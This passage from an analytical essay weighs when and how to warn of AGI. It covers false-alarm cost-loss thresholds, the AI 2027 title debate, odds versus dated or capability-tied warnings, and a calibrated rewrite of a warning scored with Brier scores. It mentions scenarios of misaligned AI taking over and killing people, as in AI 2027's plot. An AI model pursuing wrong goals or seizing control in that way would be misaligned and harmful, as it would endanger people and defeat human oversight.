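Suppose the avoidable loss is 100 and protection costs 1. If false alarms do no damage, the threshold is 1%. If a false alarm makes it 10 percentage points less likely that a later warning will prevent the loss, F is 10 and the threshold rises to 10%, which is below the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 under either median. If the drop is 50 points, the threshold is 34%. Someone whose median is five years away should then be undecided about warning of AGI by 2029, and someone whose median is ten years away should not give that warning. The research on tornado warnings found no loss of trust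 that large, though false alarms about AGI could do more damage.

Roulston and Smith's more detailed model assumes that people comply less as more warnings prove false. In one version, forecasters should wait to warn until the event is about 58% likely, if protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss and forecasts of every probability are equally common. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

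But holding back helps little if confident forecasts are rare and listeners are very intolerant of false alarms. In that case, the higher threshold reduces the expected loss by less than 5%, because these listeners respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give. Warnings about AGI probably resemble this case, since hardly any forecaster is nearly certain of a date. A forecaster who waits to be sure may not give a warning before AGI arrives.

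False alarms also damage credibility only when they are public. A government that quietly sets up a testing agency loses little credibility if AGI comes late, so the fear of raising a false alarm is a reason to be careful about public announcements but rarely a reason to delay preparation.

### Objections to the calculation

#### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

The rule multiplies a probability by a loss, so anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can seem to justify any expense. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this problem in arguments that count the loss of all future generations. Such arguments can support extreme sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would never accept those sacrifices.

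They reply that governments spend too little even without counting future generations. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, so the probability is not tiny, although Ord's estimates are matters of judgement.

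In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much to spend on reducing a similar risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of national output a year, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large.

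These percentages depend on a guess about how well the spending works. Jones assumes that spending a full year's output would remove half of the avoidable risk, and finds that if the risk is low and spending is ineffective, it can be best to spend nothing. This dependence on effectiveness also weakens the objection, because a useless measure avoids no loss and so fails the test however terrible the catastrophe. Advocates therefore have to show both that the danger is great and that their proposal would work.

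#### Soft probabilities

Estimates of the odds of AGI by 2029 are far less reliable than forecasts of rain, and nobody can show that 34% is a better figure than 20%. But Shulman and Thornley point out that a risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify action. The testing agency in the example is worthwhile whether the chance of avoiding the loss is 3% or 30%. The unreliability matters much more for the halt, which has a 25% threshold, because reasonable people could put the chance above or below it.

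Decision-makers have ways to handle unreliable probabilities. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, price hurricane insurance with a "confidence approach", which checks a decision against a wider range of probabilities when more is at stake. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. A government that refuses to use any number and does nothing is still, in effect, treating the probability as lower than the threshold for acting.

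#### Rules for the wrong technology

Laws written early may suit a kind of AI that companies soon abandon, and they can discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess until people use the technology. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans concludes that slowing AI to learn about such harms makes no sense if society can undo the roll-out later. If society can't undo it, learning from use is much riskier.

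One way to handle an uncertain date is to make rules that change with the evidence. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a cap on how much a company can scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns from the technology's use and from the passage of time. They prove that, in their model, no other kind of policy has a better worst-case guarantee. A slower pace also leaves more time for safety research and new laws. But the model has one company and one regulator able to enforce the cap, so it leaves out competition between countries, which makes real speed limits hard to agree on.

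Faster progress can strengthen the case for such a limit. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a technology more slowly when it is improving faster, if the damage from it is large and grows with its productivity.

### Resilience and the pace of institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They think resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence and should become central. Two of them had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is "normal" in the way electricity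 and the internet are, so they do not mean that its effects will be small.

Resilience does well under the cost-loss rule because much of its benefit does not depend on AGI. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is also better protected against criminals, power cuts and software bugs. If institutions do determine the pace, years may also pass between the arrival of a dangerous ability and most of its harm, giving governments more time to respond.

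That delay is less likely when the harm does not depend on institutions adopting AI. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital before the hospital has reorganised to use it. Institutions can also adopt AI quickly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming essential to American critical infrastructure faster than people can protect against the risks. Resilience measures also take time to put in place, and some, such as rebuilding a power grid, are expensive.

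The claim that resilience is neglected is also questionable. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", although this doesn't mean that working backup systems exist yet.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI down can gain valuable time, but they object to making preservation of the status quo a goal in itself. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Regular tests like these could make waiting more worthwhile, because a government would learn something from each round.

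### Long forecasts that became short

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner (2025) observes that the dates under debate have moved closer. Before ChatGPT, people who thought advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years were said to have "short timelines" and had to defend them at length. In 2016, one writer used 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was above 10%. By 2025, forecasts from company leaders and well-known sceptics mostly ranged from three to twenty years, and Toner concluded that work on technical and policy safeguards should start immediately.

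Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives examples from both ends of that range. Dario Amodei expected AI equivalent to a country of geniuses "almost certainly no later than 2030", while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, put the median date for automating all remote work at 2045. Under the constant-chance assumption, even Erdil's median implies about a 10% chance of that automation by the end of 2029.

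A reader commenting on *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should still focus on the early dates. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the world will be riskier, and plans made now will still fit the circumstances, so each person's effort will count for more. This is a reasonable way for individuals to choose projects, but a government that prepared only for early dates would neglect slow measures that could matter greatly if AGI takes ten years.

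Toner's range is narrower than the range of expert opinion as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI comes this century. That median implies about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and about the same chance between 2030 and 2032. If AGI would certainly cause the loss, those chances are high enough to justify both incident reporting and the testing agency. If AGI has only a one-in-ten chance of causing it, incident reporting is still worth its cost, but the agency can wait.

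## Ways of wording an urgent warning about AI

A government can decide how much to prepare by comparing probabilities with costs, but people who want it to act often get only a sentence or two to persuade it. People worried about AI have tried telling a story set in a particular year, stating odds, warning without a date, and warning of what will follow once AI has some measurable ability.

### A story set in a particular year

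Eli Lifland told the AXRP podcast that he and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* partly because people who talked about an AI takeover rarely worked out what one would look like. He said that a story feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. The response supports his view. By the team's count, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

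A story has to be specific, though, and each added detail makes it less likely to come true. If a plot has ten turns, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole plot is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet readers often find a detailed story more believable than a bare one, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The *AI 2027* team had to give its fictional AI particular goals, for example, and Lifland recalled thinking that those goals were only 10% or 20% likely. The team wrote a second ending, in which people slow down and survive, partly because it worried that a single ending would make it look more confident than it was.

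Readers can also take away the wrong lesson. One critic complained that many people read the scenario as a warning about losing a race with China, when it was meant to warn about unsafe AI.

#### The argument over the title

The year in the title of *AI 2027* has caused more argument than anything in its plot. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten explained that the story stayed in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

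In December 2025 the argument resumed in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post by Yudkowsky (2025), who has been warning about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years. He wrote that the title *AI 2027* gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, and that this harmed "more cooperative actors". He had not complained earlier because he thought it would have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that a complaint would probably have worked, since the team had asked Yudkowsky for advice early on and was not set on the title. Yudkowsky accepted that staying silent might have been a mistake.

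Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the debate took place, defended naming the year. He wrote that people who believe the danger is that close should say so loudly, so that others treat it with the right urgency and they can stand corrected if it doesn't happen. Another commenter thought the title would hardly matter, because nobody would hold it against the team if AI had plainly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would have been no better if it hadn't.

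Kokotajlo now thinks that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title for *AI 2027*. A reader objected that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like and is mostly about when powerful AI will arrive. Another reader suggested renaming it "If AI Was 2027". The team thought that renaming it would have large drawbacks and would only repeat what the team had said from the beginning, though it did not rule it out. It has kept the title, and its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title.

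Both sides are guessing about the title's effect, since nobody can rerun the launch under another one. Lifland's account gives each side some support. He told AXRP that the name helped make people focus on the date more than the team had expected, but also that many readers came to accept that AGI could arrive quickly, as the team had wanted. Still, a modal year was a poor choice of title, because headlines repeat the title and leave out the explanation.

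### Odds

A forecaster can give odds without promising a particular year. One forecast discussed at Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. To account for how quickly employers would use it, the forecaster separately gave a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of AGI. Readers began turning these numbers into bets and disagreed about what they implied. One calculated a one-in-sixteen chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030. Another thought the forecaster should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. Stating odds did not prevent misunderstanding, but it gave readers claims they could bet on and later settle.

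Some campaigners think that stating odds sounds too weak. In an online discussion of whether safety advocates had cried wolf, one participant argued that governments seldom act urgently when everyone asking them to hedges, and that only technical people would think less of someone for sounding too sure. But it was White House officials who declared the warnings wrong in August 2025. Another participant said that many people would accept a 10% chance of extinction to get superintelligence, but few would accept 90%, the participant's own estimate. Someone who sincerely believes 90% should say so, but saying 90% while believing 10% sacrifices accuracy for attention.

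### A warning without a date

In a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky argued that people should not wait for a clear sign that AGI is near. He cited a 1960s experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room. Most people who were alone reported it, but few did when the psychologists had two other people in the room calmly ignore it. A fire alarm helps because everyone can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expected no event to do this for AGI, since even inventors can think their own success is far away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

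If no alarm will ever sound, people have to start preparing without one, and someone can tell them so without giving a date. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took this approach in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title includes a condition and an outcome but no year.

Like other undated warnings, the book's is hard to check. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticized the book for offering almost no empirical evidence. They are not neutral, because their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs. A defender of the book replied that a chain of reasoning about a future event can be sound without data, and that sceptics dismiss experiments on AI misbehaviour as artificial anyway. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't help a listener decide whether to believe the argument. Someone who won't give a date can still say what they expect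 to see earlier, in weaker AI systems, if the argument is right.

It is also hard to avoid dates altogether, because audiences will remember even a bet or a tweet as a considered forecast. Yudkowsky thinks it is better to say "I don't know" than to publish a wrong estimate, and he has dismissed a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, whose median for AI that transforms the economy was 2050. A critic pointed out that in 2017 Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he also tweeted that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The critic took "a fair chance" to mean 50% and worked out a median date of late 2028. By the critic's reckoning, that date will turn out worse than Cotra's if AI capable of destroying humanity comes after 2037.

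### A warning tied to a capability

A conditional warning uses a test instead of a date. The warning is that AI will become dangerous once it can do a certain thing, and that governments or companies should then respond in a certain way. Anthropic's safety policy follows this pattern by requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models. A conditional warning stays useful whether AI passes the test in 2027 or 2040, and unlike most undated warnings, it can be checked.

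A badly chosen test can damage credibility much as an expired date does. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations. It classed these models as a potential threat to humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned. Meta had probably already released a model above the lower limit. Critics cited the limit as a false alarm, although The Future Society had not predicted that such a model would cause a catastrophe. Calculations are easy to count, but their number is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

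Testing abilities directly is more informative but harder. A company may have a model that passes the test months before outsiders know about it. And if the response takes three years to put in place, the test must be one that AI will pass at least three years before the danger arrives. Choosing such a test requires a forecast, so a conditional warning works best if it includes odds on when AI will pass the test.

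The AI 2027 team's forecasts are also conditional. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their documents implied that the dates did, but some of the team had assumed they did not. All their dates are now for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows training in 2027, the team will have to decide how large a slowdown would excuse a missed forecast.

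### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

In 2023, soon after politicians started listening to warnings about AI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, told colleagues that their efforts "may have been too successful too soon". He thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away. He feared that by 2028 people would have enjoyed AI's benefits and seen only its lesser harms, so the alarm of 2023 would look silly just as the risk was becoming acute. He wanted advocates to say that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, that it was quite likely more than a decade away, and that some choices could not wait. He also advised them not to antagonise people who work on AI's present harms, because those people would probably look right in five years.

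One reader replied that even if dangerous AI was 30 years away, AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people in 2033 would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected impressive AI to look mostly useful and harmless, and people to accuse the "doomers" of slowing down something wonderful. So far, polls show that most Americans are still worried, which fits the first reader's prediction, but the officials' posts of August 2025 resemble what the second reader expected.

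The backlash began before a predicted date had passed. In November 2023, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* reported that several prominent AI researchers had begun to push back hard. A year later, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

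An advocate answered him in a January 2025 essay, after asking on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already failed and receiving none. The 2023 letter calling for a pause gave no date for a disaster, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that year that AI would surpass people within 5 to 20 years cannot be proved wrong until 2043. The advocate admitted that the search was not thorough, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared the advocate's views. The request also excluded failed predictions about AI's abilities, such as Elon Musk's expired date of 2025 for AI smarter than any human.

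The essay shows that critics who make the accusation rarely cite a failed prediction. But Roose was describing how audiences react, and people can feel misled by a prediction that nobody made. The writer also thinks it will be fair to say that safety advocates cried wolf if AI able to disempower humanity does not appear within ten years at most.

Other advocates worry that the movement has tied its cause to one kind of AI. In a discussion under *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one participant feared that the movement would deservedly lose credibility if language models don't lead to superintelligence, although the danger could still be real five or fifteen years later. Another wished that someone prominent would say both that AGI is probably far away and that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger. People might still believe that person after the early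 dates predicted for AGI had passed.

#### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, proposes that people warning of AI doom stop and seriously reconsider their focus on it if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as when the post appeared. It compares this to a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell a share once its price falls to a set level, before the owner can think of reasons to keep it. The post argues that advocates have tried for two decades to frighten people into action, and that so much fear wears people out and makes them treat others badly. It also speculates that childhood trauma may be driving some of the dread, but acknowledges that this may be wrong.

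The first person to reply thought 2028 was far too early to reconsider. Most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2027 would surprise few of them. The commenter suggested reconsidering once AI companies can no longer improve their models just by spending more money and have to wait for the world to make more chips, because progress might then slow markedly.

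As a comparison, another reader imagined that forecasters in 2025 put the median date for most new cars being self-driving at 2027, then in 2028 moved it to 2030. The reader asked whether that would prove the date will always recede, and whether anyone would bet their savings against 2030. One postponement is weak evidence that the date will keep receding, but it is reasonable to ask forecasters how many postponements would change their minds.

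The proposal's main weakness is its test. The writer could not precisely define "basically like it does today". AI changed so much in the following eighteen months, when it began to prove famous open conjectures, that the test will probably not be met even if AGI is decades away.

#### Marcus's charge

Gary Marcus argued in early 2026 that forecasts of imminent AGI had sped up AI development by giving AI companies free publicity and helping convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He suspects this belief is partly why Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones. He also thinks that melodrama drew attention away from present problems such as cybercrime and fake pornography. Marcus does not dismiss the danger, and says that even 10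 or 20 years to prepare is "not a lot".

The part about Hegseth is a guess about motives, and officials had other reasons to want powerful AI. Another writer examined policies, search interest, funding and other evidence, and concluded that concern about extinction had probably not distracted people from present harms, though none of the evidence was conclusive. Marcus also called the forecasts wrong too soon. In summer 2025 he saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists except in menial work, but by the end of 2026 AI systems had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

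His point about publicity is harder to answer. Anyone who says that AI will soon be immensely powerful is advertising it, whether or not they mean to. They could at least also ask for something the AI companies would not want, such as outside inspections.

### Practices that limit the damage

Giving a median and a range has the best experimental support. Numbers helped in both the road-salting and the volcano experiments, although ranges did no better than single figures. Nobody seems to have tested this with a date for AGI. The numbers also need to be easy to find. After the newspapers' mistakes of January 2026, AI Futures Project added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed its website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first.

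Examples and arguments support separating capability from harm in a warning, but no experiments do. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but AI does not kill almost everyone until 2030. Lifland thinks that even if AI with the wrong goals took over, it would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone, so a warning needs separate odds as well as separate dates for the capability and the harm.

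The case for publishing near-term forecasts rests on one detailed example, the AI 2027 team's grading of its own scenario. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed their misses as well as their successes. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. China had also not merged its AI projects, as the scenario predicted, and leading American companies were not yet secure against the best criminal hackers. But the team was grading its own work, and it wondered whether a different survey would have shown the public interest it had predicted. Outside graders would be more convincing. It is unknown whether such grading makes an audience more trusting.

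There is a good argument, but no evidence yet, for writers saying in advance what would change their minds. People find it easier to choose a fair test before they need an excuse. The writer who proposed 2028 and the one who allowed ten years both did this, but neither deadline has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether they or their readers will keep to those tests.

Announcing revisions in both directions has worked only partly for the AI 2027 team. When the team's dates moved later, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". When the dates moved earlier, in April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues published the change under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They also planned quarterly updates, since a regular schedule makes a change look less like a retreat.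 One reader advised the team to write its own very short summary, such as "nearly unchanged: 2028 not 2027", before journalists wrote one for it.

### One warning rewritten

Suppose someone said in December 2026, "AGI will arrive in 2027, and it will destroy us unless governments act now." A calibrated version might read as follows (the numbers are invented).

> I think there is a 25% chance that AI will be able to run AI research without human help by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance by the end of 2031. There is a 20% chance that this happens after 2038 or never. If companies build such AI without better ways to control it, I see a 10% chance that it kills more than a million people within ten years. Governments should require companies to report serious incidents within months, and start setting up a testing agency now, because that takes three years. I will update these odds every six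 months. If AI still can't reliably finish a week-long software task by the end of 2027, I will move my dates later. If it can finish a three-month task by then, I will move them earlier.

| Original | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI" | AI that can run AI research without human help | People define AGI differently, while observers could test this ability |
| "will arrive in 2027" | Odds for three dates | Listeners can see the median and how uncertain it is |
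| "it will destroy us" | A 10% chance of a defined disaster | The ability could arrive without the harm, and survivors could score the claim |
| "unless governments act now" | Two measures, with the time each takes | Officials know what to do and why it can't wait |
| Nothing | Regular updates and two tests | Listeners know beforehand what would count for or against the forecast |

The phrase "better ways to control it" is still vague, and a longer version of the warning would include how to test those methods. Most newspapers wouldn't have room for even this version. A speaker who wants newspapers to include the odds could offer a single sentence: "There is a one-in-four chance that AI will be running its own research by the end of 2028, and preparing takes three years."

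The next table compares the two warnings in three possible futures. The Brier scores are averages over the three dates, and the original warning counts as a forecast of 100% probability for each date.

| What happens | How the original reads | How the rewritten version reads | Score, original | Score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gains the ability in late 2027 | Exactly right about the date | Too cautious, though it gave a real chance of this. Incident reporting is in place, but the agency is not ready | 0.00 | 0.28 |
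| AI gains it in 2036 | Nine years too early | Two dates passed without the event, which the speaker had called 75% and 50% likely. The agency has been open for six years | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| AI has not gained it by the end of 2038 | Wrong | The speaker gave this a one-in-five chance and should lose some trust | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The overconfident speaker looks better in the first future, and journalists would probably call that person a prophet. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, and careful wording does not remove it. Under the odds in the rewritten warning, the careful speaker has an expected score of 0.20 and the overconfident speaker 0.48. The 10% claim needs separate scoring. If companies build such AI without better controls and no disaster follows within ten years, the claim scores 0.01. If they find better controls first, nobody will be able to test the claim.
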